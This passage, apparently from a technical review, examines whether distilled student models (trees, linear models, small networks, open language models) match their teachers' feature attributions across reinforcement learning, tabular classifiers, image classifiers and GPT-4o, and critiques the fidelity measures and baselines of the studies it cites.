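| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

For the DQN teacher, the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression (78.0% against 73.0%) but earned less than a quarter of logistic regression's return. Some disagreements with the teacher crash the lander, while others may correct the teacher's mistakes. Students that beat their teachers are not unusual on this task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree averaged 233 on LunarLander, compared with 149 for its PPO teacher. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with continuous actions, the tree did worse than its teacher, averaging 5,023 against 8,898.

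The Atari results in *ReShap* also include two students with perfect fidelity but no decisions to explain, because their A2C teachers, for Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, each took a single action throughout the recorded episodes. The tree distilled from the Ms. Pac-Man teacher is one leaf covering 173,506 states, with a Gini importance of zero for every feature. Qian and colleagues rightly treat both cases as uninformative. These are extreme versions of the power-grid case, and they show why a study should report how often the teacher takes its most common action.

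### What those experiments suggest about importance

Both Atari studies compute SHAP values for the teachers but do not compare them with importances for the students. The published trees and formulas allow a rough comparison. In the study by Qian and Zhao, feature 12 contributed most to the PPO teacher's output on Ms. Pac-Man and is also the first feature the student tree tests. On RoadRunner, feature 8 strongly influenced the A2C teacher and is the first feature tested by the tree distilled from it. This is modest evidence of agreement. With 16 features, a randomly chosen first test would match the teacher's top feature one time in 16. But the method selected the trees' training states using the teacher's SHAP values, which may have made those features more useful to the trees.

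The LunarLander formulas in *ReShap* give a less favourable result. Vertical velocity had the largest SHAP values for all three teachers. It also has the largest weight in the linear formula fitted to the A2C teacher (−3.29) and the second largest in the PPO formula (−2.69). But its weight in the DQN formula is −0.03, the smallest of all eight features, so that formula barely uses its teacher's most important feature.

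The fault probably lies in how the linear student represents actions. It predicts the action's number, where 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. The order is arbitrary. Suppose a faster descent makes the teacher switch to the main engine, from the left engine in some states and from the right engine in equally many others. The action number rises by one in the first case and falls by one in the second, so the average effect is zero and a linear formula gives vertical velocity no weight. A student that predicts a separate probability for each action, as logistic regression does, avoids this problem.

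Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, published rankings for trees and their teachers, but with a different measure for each. The trees were scored by their own importances and the teachers by input × gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The rankings combine results for DQN and PPO teachers:

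| Rank on cart-pole | Trees | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pole's angular velocity | cart's position |
| 2 | pole's angle | pole's angular velocity |
| 3 | cart's velocity | cart's velocity |
| 4 | cart's position | pole's angle |

The Spearman correlation between these two rankings is −0.4. For LunarLander's eight features it is 0.79, and vertical velocity comes first in both rankings. Yet fidelity was higher on cart-pole (86% to 93%) than on LunarLander (about 70%). Higher fidelity therefore did not ensure agreement, though two tasks are too few to show that it reduces agreement.

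Much of the cart-pole disagreement may come from the measure, which multiplies by the input's value. A good controller keeps the pole's angle close to zero, so the angle gets a low score even if the network responds strongly to changes in it. The cart can balance the pole well away from the centre of the track, so its position can have a larger value and a higher score. Stieger offers two other explanations, that the teachers learned to stay near the centre and that their outputs change little with angle when the pole is already upright.

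To test the rankings, Stieger trained new controllers with some features removed. On cart-pole, controllers without the cart's position did about as well as those with every feature, while DQN controllers without the pole's angle failed to learn. The trees' ranking therefore better predicted which features a new controller needs. This doesn't show which features the original networks used, because a controller trained without the cart's position can learn a different policy. On LunarLander, removing the features the trees ranked lowest generally did more harm than removing those the teachers' scores ranked lowest.

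Stieger's trees are another example of the gap between fidelity and success. The LunarLander trees almost never solved the task. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, trees had fidelity above 95% but solved the task less often than the cart-pole trees that imitated PPO.

### SHAP values of classifiers and their surrogates

Classifiers are easier to compare, because their outputs don't affect later inputs. In *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023) introduced ShapGAP, the average distance between the teacher's and student's SHAP vectors, and tested it on two standard datasets. One has 569 breast tumours with 30 features each, and the other has 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features each. They fitted logistic regression and decision trees to the teacher's predictions, using trees with a maximum depth of 3, 4 or 5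 and one of three levels of pruning. All results are averages over ten train-test splits.

On both datasets, logistic regression matched the teacher's predictions more often than the trees did, but its SHAP values were much further from the teacher's. Mariotti and colleagues conclude that trees can be better surrogates despite their lower fidelity, because their explanations are closer to the teacher's.

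This is direct evidence that fidelity and attribution agreement can rank students differently, but the comparison may favour trees because the teacher was a random forest, which is made of decision trees. A forest's output, like a small tree's, changes in steps as a feature crosses a threshold, whereas logistic regression responds gradually across the feature's whole range. The result might be different for a neural network with smooth outputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues also used a forest as the teacher, and also found that a linear student could match its predictions well while using different variables.

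Different units may be another reason for the large gap. Mariotti and colleagues used the standard SHAP package, whose fast method for linear models explains a logistic regression's log-odds by default, while its fast method for trees explains a forest's probability. Suppose both models have one feature, and it raises the predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The feature's SHAP value is 0.4 for the forest and, in log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the logistic regression, so the Euclidean gap is 1.8 even though the models' predictions are identical. If the experiment used the default settings, the Euclidean results partly reflect this mismatch. The cosine version of ShapGAP would be less affected because it ignores the length of the vectors.

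Correlated features could also widen the gap. The breast cancer data include near-duplicates such as a tumour's radius and perimeter. If two features are almost always equal and the teacher's output is the first feature, a linear student with weights of 5 and −4 gives almost the same output. On an input where both features are 2 above their means, the teacher's SHAP values are (2, 0) and the student's are (10, −8), a Euclidean distance of 11.3.

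A student that always gives the same output would be only 2 away from this teacher, because all its SHAP values are zero. In general, the Euclidean ShapGAP of a constant student is the average length of the teacher's vectors:

$$\mathrm{ShapGAP}_{L2}(\text{constant}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi^T(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

Any student whose gap is larger than the constant student's does worse on this measure than a model that explains nothing. This can happen even when the student's importances are in exactly the right proportions. If the teacher's values are (0.2, 0.1) and a student's are (0.6, 0.3), the student's gap is 0.45, while the constant student's is 0.22.

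This baseline matters especially for the credit data. The strongest pruning setting removes any branch that lowers impurity by less than 0.1 for each leaf it adds. Few single features separate good credit risks from bad ones that well, so some of the most heavily pruned trees may have had only one leaf. Their small ShapGAP would then show only that their attributions are small. Trees that keep several splits are a fairer comparison with logistic regression.

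Some researchers want to use the surrogate's SHAP values in place of the teacher's. Exact Shapley values are slow to compute for most models, but a fast method exists for trees. Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, therefore proposed computing them on a surrogate of the original model. They acknowledged that explanations from surrogates are approximate and cannot always be trusted, and they introduced a measure called Top j Similarity to compare two explanations.

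*Can we Agree?* (2023) defines this measure as the top-k overlap described earlier, calculated for each input and then averaged. Two lists of five features drawn at random would have an average overlap of 0.17 if drawn from the 30 breast cancer features and 0.25 if drawn from 20 features.

For small trees, j also has to be small. A tree of depth 3 can use at most seven features, so its top-ten list must include at least three that it doesn't use.

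## Changing the input and watching the teacher

An analyst can also test a student's importances on the teacher. The analyst changes the values of the features that the student ranks highest for some input, then runs the teacher on the altered input. If the teacher relies on those features, its output should often change.

Changing an input and watching the teacher takes two runs per input, one before the change and one after. Computing a full set of importances can take far more. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts with a standard method would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100.

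The test can reveal an error that measuring fidelity does not. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example, the student uses only x₁, but shuffling x₁ never changes the teacher's output, so the student's feature importances are wrong for the teacher.

The test is worse at finding features that the student leaves out. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.99, the tree uses only x₁, but shuffling either x₁ or x₂ changes the teacher's output 25% of the time. Shuffling only x₁ would seem to support the tree and would miss the teacher's use of x₂.

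The analyst therefore needs to alter other features too. If the teacher's output often changes when the analyst alters the student's top features, this shows only that the teacher responds to them. To show that the student ranked them correctly, the analyst must also find that the output changes more often than it does for other feature sets of the same size. In the example, the two rates are equal.

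### Altering sprites in Atari games

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) ran an early version of this test on 13 games. They trained one teacher on each game for a million time steps. The teachers were Rainbow agents, which combine several improvements to the deep Q-network.

These agents take pixels as input, and a single pixel means little to a person, so Sieusahai and Guzdial divided each frame into sprites. They treated the most common colour as background and grouped the remaining pixels into connected blocks of one colour. The student's features were the position, velocity and appearance of each sprite. The fidelity of decision trees fitted to the agents' recorded actions ranged from 74.1% on Boxing to 98.7% on Kung Fu Master.

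To choose the alterations, they used an ensemble of 100 trees, because a single tree has too few splits to search. For each state they:

1. ranked the sprites by the highest SHAP value among each sprite's features, and selected the top 10%;
2. followed the splits of each tree for three levels, which divided the recorded states into eight groups, and drew one state from each group;
3. copied the selected sprites' values from each of these 800 states into the original state, giving 800 altered versions;
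4. kept the version that most reduced the ensemble's score for its original action;
5. ran the agent on that version.

The agent had no influence on the first four steps, so the search could not exploit the agent's particular weaknesses. Sieusahai and Guzdial collected 200 altered states per game. On average, the agent changed its action in 72% of cases, from 40.6% on Asterix to 94.6% on Ms. Pac-Man. They interpret this as strong alignment between how the surrogate and the agent make decisions.

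The rate of change had little to do with fidelity, as these six games illustrate:

| Game | Tree's fidelity | Agent changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| Gopher | 93.5% | 46.8% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 94.6% |

Across all 13 games, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.08. This could mean that fidelity is a poor guide to whether a student has found the right sprites, or that some agents change their actions more readily than others, no matter which sprites are altered.

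### Why 72% is weaker evidence than it looks

Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report what happens when they alter random or low-ranked sprites, so we don't know how much of the 72% is due to the student's ranking. Some change would occur anyway. If an agent uses action a in a share $p_a$ of states, then two states drawn independently from its games call for different actions with probability

$$1-\sum_a p_a^2.$$

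Breakout has four actions, so the agent's actions in two random states differ at most 75% of the time, and only if it uses all four equally often. For an agent that takes one action 80% of the time, the maximum is 36%. By that standard, 40.6% on Asterix could be a strong result and 70% on another game a weak one. The study doesn't report how often each agent used each action.

The 92.5% on Breakout is higher than replacing the whole frame at random could produce. The student may have identified the sprites that matter and correctly predicted which changes would alter the action. Alternatively, the altered frames may have been so unusual that the agent defaulted to an action it rarely takes in normal play. Altering random sprites in the same way would help distinguish these explanations, since those frames would be unusual too.

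A second useful control would be to always alter the player's sprite. In Sieusahai and Guzdial's illustrated examples, this sprite and the ones it interacts with had the highest SHAP values. Almost any competent agent has to respond to its own position, so this rule might do nearly as well without using a student.

The search also biases the rate upward, because it keeps the most effective of 800 alterations. The result therefore shows how often a well-chosen change to the top sprites affects the agent, and a typical change may do so much less often.

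The altered states also came from the ensemble, not from the single tree that a person would read. Sieusahai and Guzdial don't expect this to matter, since the two had similar fidelity. But similar fidelity doesn't show that the result would be the same, so the test would need repeating with alterations based on the single tree.

The altered frames may also be unrealistic. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that blurring or masking part of a screen produces images that the game never would, and that the network's response to them may mean little. Copying sprites is less crude, but it can still put a ball from one state inside a brick from another. It can also change more than the analyst intends. Moving the paddle, for example, also changes its distance from the ball, so a new action doesn't show whether the agent was using the paddle's position or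 that distance. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

Their solution is to alter the game's internal state and let the game draw the screen. They used this to test a popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. A heatmap of the pixels that most affected one agent's output highlighted the tunnel, but when they moved the tunnel to other positions, the highlighting did not follow it consistently. They also found 46 claims about agents in papers that used these heatmaps, and only three had additional experimental support.

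### Tests with a baseline

More recent work on language models includes the missing comparisons. Liu and colleagues used small Qwen models to explain GPT-4o, though they did not train the small models to imitate it. The features were worked examples in a prompt. In one test, they removed the examples that the small model ranked as least important for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. In another, they added harmful examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution.

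Both tests included random deletion as a baseline and GPT-4o's own importances as a benchmark. The first column below averages eight tasks and the second averages three:

| Source of the ranking | Examples removed without much loss | Accuracy after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.9% | 85.0% |
| Small model | 55.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o itself | 60.5% | 93.1% |

Liu and colleagues report that the small models achieved 91.7% of the benchmark in the first test. But random deletion achieved 76%, because many of the examples were redundant. The small models' improvement over random deletion was about 65% of the improvement from GPT-4o's own importances in the first test, and 95% in the second.

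This is good evidence that one model's importances can be useful for another. But the cases were favourable, because the small models had already passed a check against GPT-4o's own explanations. Deleting a whole example also leaves a fairly normal prompt, which avoids some of the problems with altered game frames.

Random choice can still be too weak a baseline. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on a language model's own prompts and responses, which is closer to distillation. A second network then used the surrogate to select the prompt sentences that most influenced a given sentence of the response. In the main test, each prompt listed facts about a person, and the language model had to turn them into a short biography.

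Rezaee and colleagues reran the language model with only the selected sentences, then with only the others. If the selection is right, the first run should preserve the content of the original output sentence better than the second. They scored each run from 0 to 1 on how well it did this and subtracted the second score from the first. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, and a score based on whether the new text implies the original sentence, the difference was 0.108 for their method and −0.244 for random selection.

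A program that looks for prompt facts worded like the output scored 0.060. When the score was instead the probability that the language model gives to the original sentence, the program scored 0.725 and the trained method 0.124. Biographies repeat much of their source's wording, so this task suits text matching, but the result still shows that a surrogate can easily beat random selection and do worse than a rule that uses no information about the model.

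### Eleven language models

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, made the same changes to the inputs of eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and compared their responses. None of the models was distilled from another for the test, so the results show how well one independently developed model can stand in for another rather than what a student learns from its teacher.

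The main dataset, BoolQ, has 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains relevant information. For a prompt x, the study takes the log-odds that model M gives to "true":

$$\ell_M(x)=\log P_M(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P_M(\text{false}\mid x).$$

The attribution of sentence i is the change in the log-odds when that sentence is deleted:

$$\Delta\ell_M(x,i)=\ell_M(x)-\ell_M(x_{\setminus i}).$$

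If the log-odds fall from 3 to 1 when a sentence is deleted, that sentence's attribution is 2. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over all prompts. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions over all 27,516 deletions, which cover the passage, the question and the instructions.

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was .718 and the median attribution fidelity was .451. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models with similar predictions often have different feature attributions.

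To interpret the .451, they estimated how high it would be if the models ignored what each sentence said. They shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, from questions with the same correct answer and the same pair of answers from the two models. This left a median of .175, nearly all of it from deleting the question, which moves both models away from their original answer whatever the question is about. For passage sentences alone, shuffling left only .017, compared with an observed median of .404, so the models agree to some extent about the content.

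Random variation explains very little of the remaining disagreement. Some commercial models give slightly different results when the same test is repeated, which limits how well any other model can match them. The lowest limit for any pair was .913, and dividing each pair's result by its limit raised the median only from .451 to .455.

Agreement was much weaker for single words. In a sample of 10,000 word deletions per model, median attribution fidelity fell to .168, while prediction fidelity stayed at .719. The floor of .175 is for whole sentences, so falling below it doesn't show that agreement about words is no better than noise. Noise doesn't explain the drop either, because the open models give identical results on every run and their median still fell from .399 to .165. As with the grouped features earlier, two models can agree about a large unit while disagreeing about its parts.

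The choice of measure mattered here too. Open models can also be compared by their attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each part of its input. The median squared correlation between two models' average attention was .904, but one model's attention explained only .002 of the variation in another's attributions. Attention can't be negative, so it doesn't indicate which answer a sentence supports. When the comparison ignored the sign of the attributions, attention still explained only .199 of the variation.

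### Agreement on the answer

The gap between .718 and .451 is less informative than it seems, because the mix of questions affects the two figures differently. If two models both give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", their log-odds will be strongly correlated even if their confidence is unrelated among questions with the same answer. An attribution compares two versions of the same question, so most of the difference between "true" and "false" questions cancels out.

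Chlenski and colleagues repeated the analysis within each answer, and then only for questions that both models got right:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| "True", both models right | .214 | .559 |
| "False", both models right | .197 | .508 |

Overall, the two models agree more on confidence than on the effects of deleting sentences, but this gap nearly closes within one answer. When both models are right, the gap reverses, and they agree more on the effects of deleting sentences.

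The reversal is also biased, because keeping only correct answers to "true" questions removes every case in which either model's log-odds are negative. This narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. Chlenski and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic to report alongside the main result. I think it rules out reading the headline drop from .718 to .451 as a measure of how often models reach the same answer for different reasons.

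Prediction fidelity was still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was .94. The two were almost unrelated in the Atari results, but those compared different games, while these compare different models on the same questions. The 55 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in ten of them, and the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with the others on both measures.

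### Explaining GPT-4o with an open model

An average over all prompts may not help someone who needs to explain one particular answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for prompts on which Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, is a good guide to GPT-4o. Their indicator measures how strongly Qwen's answer depends on a single sentence of the passage, as the largest drop in support for that answer when one sentence is deleted. Calculating it requires no access to GPT-4o.

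On the third of prompts with the highest values, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. On that same third, picking a sentence at random would find GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would find it 63% of the time.

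The word-overlap baseline changes how impressive the 82% is. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, argues for scoring a surrogate by how much of a reference predictor's error it removes. Applying the same idea here, Qwen removes 75% of the errors made by random choice, but 51% of those made by word overlap:

$$1-\frac{1-0.82}{1-0.29}=0.75,\qquad 1-\frac{1-0.82}{1-0.63}=0.51.$$

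That is still a substantial improvement, and Qwen also provides information that word overlap can't, such as which answer a sentence supports. The pattern held for the other five models accessed through an API, with matches of 76% to 86% on the favourable prompts and 43% to 53% on the rest.

Qwen's confidence in its answer was not a useful substitute for this indicator, because ranking prompts by confidence did not raise the match for any of the six models. A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, for example when several sentences give the same information.

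Much of the agreement probably comes from the prompts. On the same favourable prompts, pairs of the six API models agreed with each other 78% of the time, about as often as Qwen agreed with them. Many of these passages probably contain one sentence that plainly answers the question, and any capable model would use it.

The method also works mainly when the answer is "true", which Qwen gave on more than 80% of the favourable prompts. When Qwen answered "false", the match on favourable prompts was only 53% to 68% across the six models. A passage often states a true claim in a single sentence, but a "false" answer may depend on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal.

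Mistakes are even harder to study this way. When one of the six models gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, their top sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time on the favourable prompts. When Qwen answered correctly, they matched 40% to 49% of the time. An open model that doesn't make the same error could therefore mislead an engineer who uses it to investigate a closed model's error.

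## Neural students and training for matching attributions

A neural student isn't restricted to single-feature splits and few leaves as a small decision tree is, but it could still rely on the wrong one of two correlated features, because that problem comes from the data. Much of the evidence on neural students concerns image classifiers, whose features are pixels and attributions are heatmaps.

### Twelve pairs of image classifiers

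In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled three large networks into four small ones. Two teachers, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B7, were convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The third, ViT-L, was a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image from its first layer onward. The students were three convolutional networks (ResNet-34, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV4) and a small vision transformer, ViT-S.

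Each student learned from a mixture of true labels and teacher outputs:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\,T^2 L_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The weight α sets how much the teacher's outputs count. The temperature T flattens both models' probabilities, so the classes to which the teacher assigns lower probability have more influence.

Czufarow and Babin made two heatmaps for each image. Grad-CAM gives a coarse map of the regions that raise the score of the chosen class, and Guided Grad-CAM adds pixel-level detail. They scored both maps against hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The mass score is the share of a map's total heat that lies inside the outline. For an object of N pixels, the rank score is the share of the N hottest pixels that lie inside it.

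They first varied α and T for a ResNet-34 student of ResNet-152. The top row gives the undistilled student's scores, and the others give percentage changes from it:

| α | T | Accuracy | Coarse mass | Coarse rank | Fine mass | Fine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| undistilled | – | 73.3% | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 74.0% | +4.0% | +0.3% | −8.0% | +4.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 74.0% | +5.9% | −0.9% | −8.6% | +5.3% |
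| 0.5 | 4 | 73.3% | −10.2% | −6.9% | −10.8% | −15.9% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 73.4% | −8.3% | −4.7% | −8.5% | −11.2% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 71.6% | −16.2% | −26.8% | −20.5% | −22.3% |

A weight α of 0.9 harmed all four scores, while a weight of 0.1 roughly preserved coarse localisation. At α = 0.5, raising the temperature T from 1 to 4 moved the fine rank score from 5.3% above the baseline to 15.9% below it. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 then lowered it by only another 6.4 points. These results don't support Czufarow and Babin's conclusion that α matters far more than temperature.

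The good result at α = 0.1 is also weak evidence of inheritance, because that student learned mostly from the labels. Some of the changes may come from extra training rather than from the teacher. The students started from pretrained weights and trained for 15 more epochs, but the baseline appears to be the pretrained network without that extra training, since its accuracy, 73.314%, is the published figure for a standard downloadable ResNet-34. Fine mass fell by at least 8% in every setting, and it might have fallen as much in a student trained for 15 more epochs on labels alone.

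The experiment with all twelve pairs gives a better view of the teacher's influence. These are the fine mass scores:

| | Undistilled | Taught by ResNet-152 | Taught by EfficientNet-B7 | Taught by ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | – | 0.339 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.228 | 0.185 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.159 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
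| ViT-S | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.032 |

ResNet-152 scored ten times as high as ViT-L, yet their ResNet-34 students scored almost the same. The choice of teacher made little difference for the convolutional students. Czufarow and Babin call this a student bottleneck and say that convolutional students lose fine detail. ResNet-34 and MobileNetV4 lost fine detail, but EfficientNet-B0 gained about a third. The vision transformer benefited most from convolutional teachers. Its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 80.8%, its coarse mass rose by 40–52%, and its fine mass rose by 22–26%.

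Czufarow and Babin also report that distillation improved coarse localisation in most students. Whether it did so for ResNet-34 depends on which of two baseline figures is right. The undistilled network has a coarse mass of 0.063 in this experiment and 0.092 in the previous one, though its accuracy is the same in both. The distilled versions score about 0.083, which is 32% above the lower figure and 9% below the higher one.

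### Matching the object or matching the teacher

All of these scores compare a heatmap with the outline of an object, not with the teacher's heatmap. Suppose a teacher recognises boats by the water around them. A student that inherits the teacher's attributions will get a low score, while one that relies on the hull will get a high score.

The ViT-S student of ViT-L lost 54% of its fine mass, the largest fall in the study, but its average scores nearly matched its teacher's: 0.100 for both in coarse mass, 0.032 for both in fine mass, 0.150 against 0.151 in coarse rank, and 0.037 against 0.038 in fine rank. The student that did worst when judged by object outlines may therefore be the one that inherited the most from its teacher. Matching averages can't confirm this, because two heatmaps can put the same share of heat on a bird while one highlights the beak and the other the legs.

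*Knowledge Distillation Changes Where Models Look* (Day, 2025), a student project, did compare student networks with their teacher. Day distilled a ResNet-101 into four ResNets on photographs of birds, scored how much each network relied on each part of the bird, and computed Spearman's coefficient between the student's and teacher's scores for each image. Giving more weight to the teacher's outputs raised the agreement. This is compatible with the results at α = 0.9, since a student's heatmaps can move closer to its teacher's and further from the outlines of objects.

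Day's results also include networks trained without the teacher. Their average coefficients were already above about 0.86, so distillation can account for only a small part of the agreement. Large parts of a bird probably receive more attribution than small ones in any network. There was more room for improvement in the outputs. For the smallest student, ResNet-18, the rank correlation with the teacher's outputs rose from 0.26 without distillation to 0.50 with the strongest distillation.

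### Matching activity inside the network

A neural student can also learn from the teacher's internal activations, which a tree has no counterpart for. The obvious difficulty is that a large teacher's activations contain much that a small student doesn't need. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* introduces SubDistill, a method for students that need only a few of the teacher's classes. It selects the relevant part of each layer as follows:

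1. For each training image, compute the teacher's margin Δ, the log of the ratio between its probabilities for its first and second choices.
2. At the chosen layer, record the activations a, with their average subtracted, and the gradient c of Δ with respect to them.
3. Keep the K leading eigenvectors of the matrix

$$M = E[ac^\top + ca^\top] + \tfrac{2}{\beta}E[aa^\top] + 2\beta E[cc^\top].$$

The second term of M gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the third to directions to which the margin is sensitive. The first gives more weight to directions where the two combine to raise the margin. The constant β puts activations and gradients on the same scale.

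For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations. The first has a variance of 9 and no effect on the margin. The second has a variance of 1, and the margin's slope with respect to it is always 3. Ordinary principal component analysis, which uses only variance, would keep the first. With the recommended β, here √(10/9), M is 17.1 for the first direction and 20.9 for the second, so SubDistill keeps the second.

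The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs and these selected activations. Writing U for the matrix of selected directions and $a_S$ for the student's centred activations, the loss at each layer is

$$E\big[\lVert V a_S - U^\top a\rVert^2\big].$$

The matrix V can rotate or reflect the student's activations but not stretch them, so the student itself has to learn the teacher's representation.

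The main comparison of heatmaps used a ResNet18 teacher and a narrower ResNet18 student that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the margin backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The heatmaps of SubDistill's student correlated more strongly with the teacher's than those of a student trained only on outputs, both with 80% of the training data and with 25%, and the difference was larger with 25%. The training methods ranked in the same order for trucks and cats, and under two other attribution methods.

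SubDistill's students were also more accurate, at 93.6% against 90.8% with the larger dataset and 89.7% against 83.5% with the smaller. Their better agreement about which pixels matter may therefore come from better imitation in general. SubDistill may also have an advantage because the heatmaps explain the same margin it uses to choose its directions, although it doesn't train on any heatmaps.

### A misleading digit

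In a later experiment, students could match the teacher on the training images by using a digit instead of the bird. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of each bird photograph. Each kind of bird always had the same digit in the training images, but the digits were random in the test images. The teachers had learned from ordinary photographs and classified at least 97% of the test images correctly despite the digits.

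This is close to Lakkaraju and Bastani's example of two equal features. On the training images, a student that reads the digit can match the teacher's choice of bird almost perfectly. With digits on every image, accuracy on the test set was:

| Teacher → student | Outputs only | Best of three other layer-matching methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 → narrower ResNet18 | 45.6% | 61.6% | 86.4% |
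| WideResNet101 → MobileNetV4 | 32.0% | 30.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B → EfficientFormerV2 | 24.0% | 28.5% | 58.3% |

Guessing would give 20%. The three other methods barely helped in the second and third pairs, so learning from internal layers wasn't enough by itself.

To see what the students relied on, Chormai and colleagues divided each image into 16 patches and measured how much the output changed when they replaced each patch. For the corner with the digit, they swapped in a different digit. The output-only student and one of the other layer-matching students relied mainly on that corner. Of the three students, only SubDistill's had patch scores that correlated positively with the teacher's.

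This test is more convincing than the earlier heatmaps because it changes the image and observes the output, whereas SubDistill trains on activations and gradients. An analyst should expect a weaker result, for two reasons. The patch scores are averages over three training runs, which removes some of the variation a single student would show. Chormai and colleagues also tuned every method on images with random digits, and anyone who has such images could add them to the training set and break the correlation directly.

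### Adding attributions to the loss

A more direct approach penalises the student for differing from the teacher's attributions:

$$L = L_{\text{outputs}} + \lambda\, d(\phi^T,\phi^S),$$

where d is a distance between the two sets of attributions and λ is its weight. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) applies this to a network that estimates distances from radar and camera data. Its penalty is the cosine distance between the two models' heatmaps. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, the student learns from the teacher's explanations over groups of features.

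The choice of attribution method affects what the student can learn. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) inserted a teacher's attribution maps into a smaller translation model's attention, the part that determines which source words it draws on. Maps based on attention were among the most helpful, while most gradient-based maps helped less. They also trained a separate network to reproduce each type of map, and the maps it reproduced most accurately were also the most useful to students. A student's success is therefore a poor test of whether a map describes its teacher correctly, because the most faithful map might be hard to learn.

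Some designers may care only about how the features rank in importance. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, imposed a teacher's ranking on a linear student. The task was artificial, with ten features, 1,000 training examples and a teacher with 16 hidden units. They measured importance with integrated gradients, which add up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline input to the real one. They then divided each feature's attribution by the total size of all the attributions.

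The constraint covers pairs of features that the teacher ranks clearly, meaning that the estimated probability that feature u scores higher than feature v on a batch of data is above 0.7. For these pairs, the student must show a similar difference in scores. The penalty is zero if the student's difference is within one standard deviation of the teacher's average (and at least 0.005), and it grows with the distance outside this range. When the gradients of the penalty and the prediction error conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each, so that a small step reduces both.

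| Model | Squared error on validation data | Ordering penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.85 | – |
| Linear student without the constraint | 1,004 | 0.0004 |
| Linear student with the constraint | 292 | 0.0005 |

The constraint was meant to improve the ordering but did not. Fouladi and Rahmani emphasise the 71% fall in error and suggest that the unconstrained student settled in a poor minimum. But every minimum of a linear model's squared error is equally good, so a fully trained student without the constraint can't have a higher training error than one with it. With 1,000 examples and 11 parameters, validation error should be close to training error, so the unconstrained student had probably not finished training.

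The importance score may explain why the ordering didn't change, because it averages signed attributions, which can cancel. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around the baseline, every feature of a linear student has an expected score of zero, whatever its weight. The constraint would then have had little to act on. The student also learned from the true values instead of the teacher's outputs, so the experiment tests the transfer of an ordering rather than distillation.

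### When the training target is also the test

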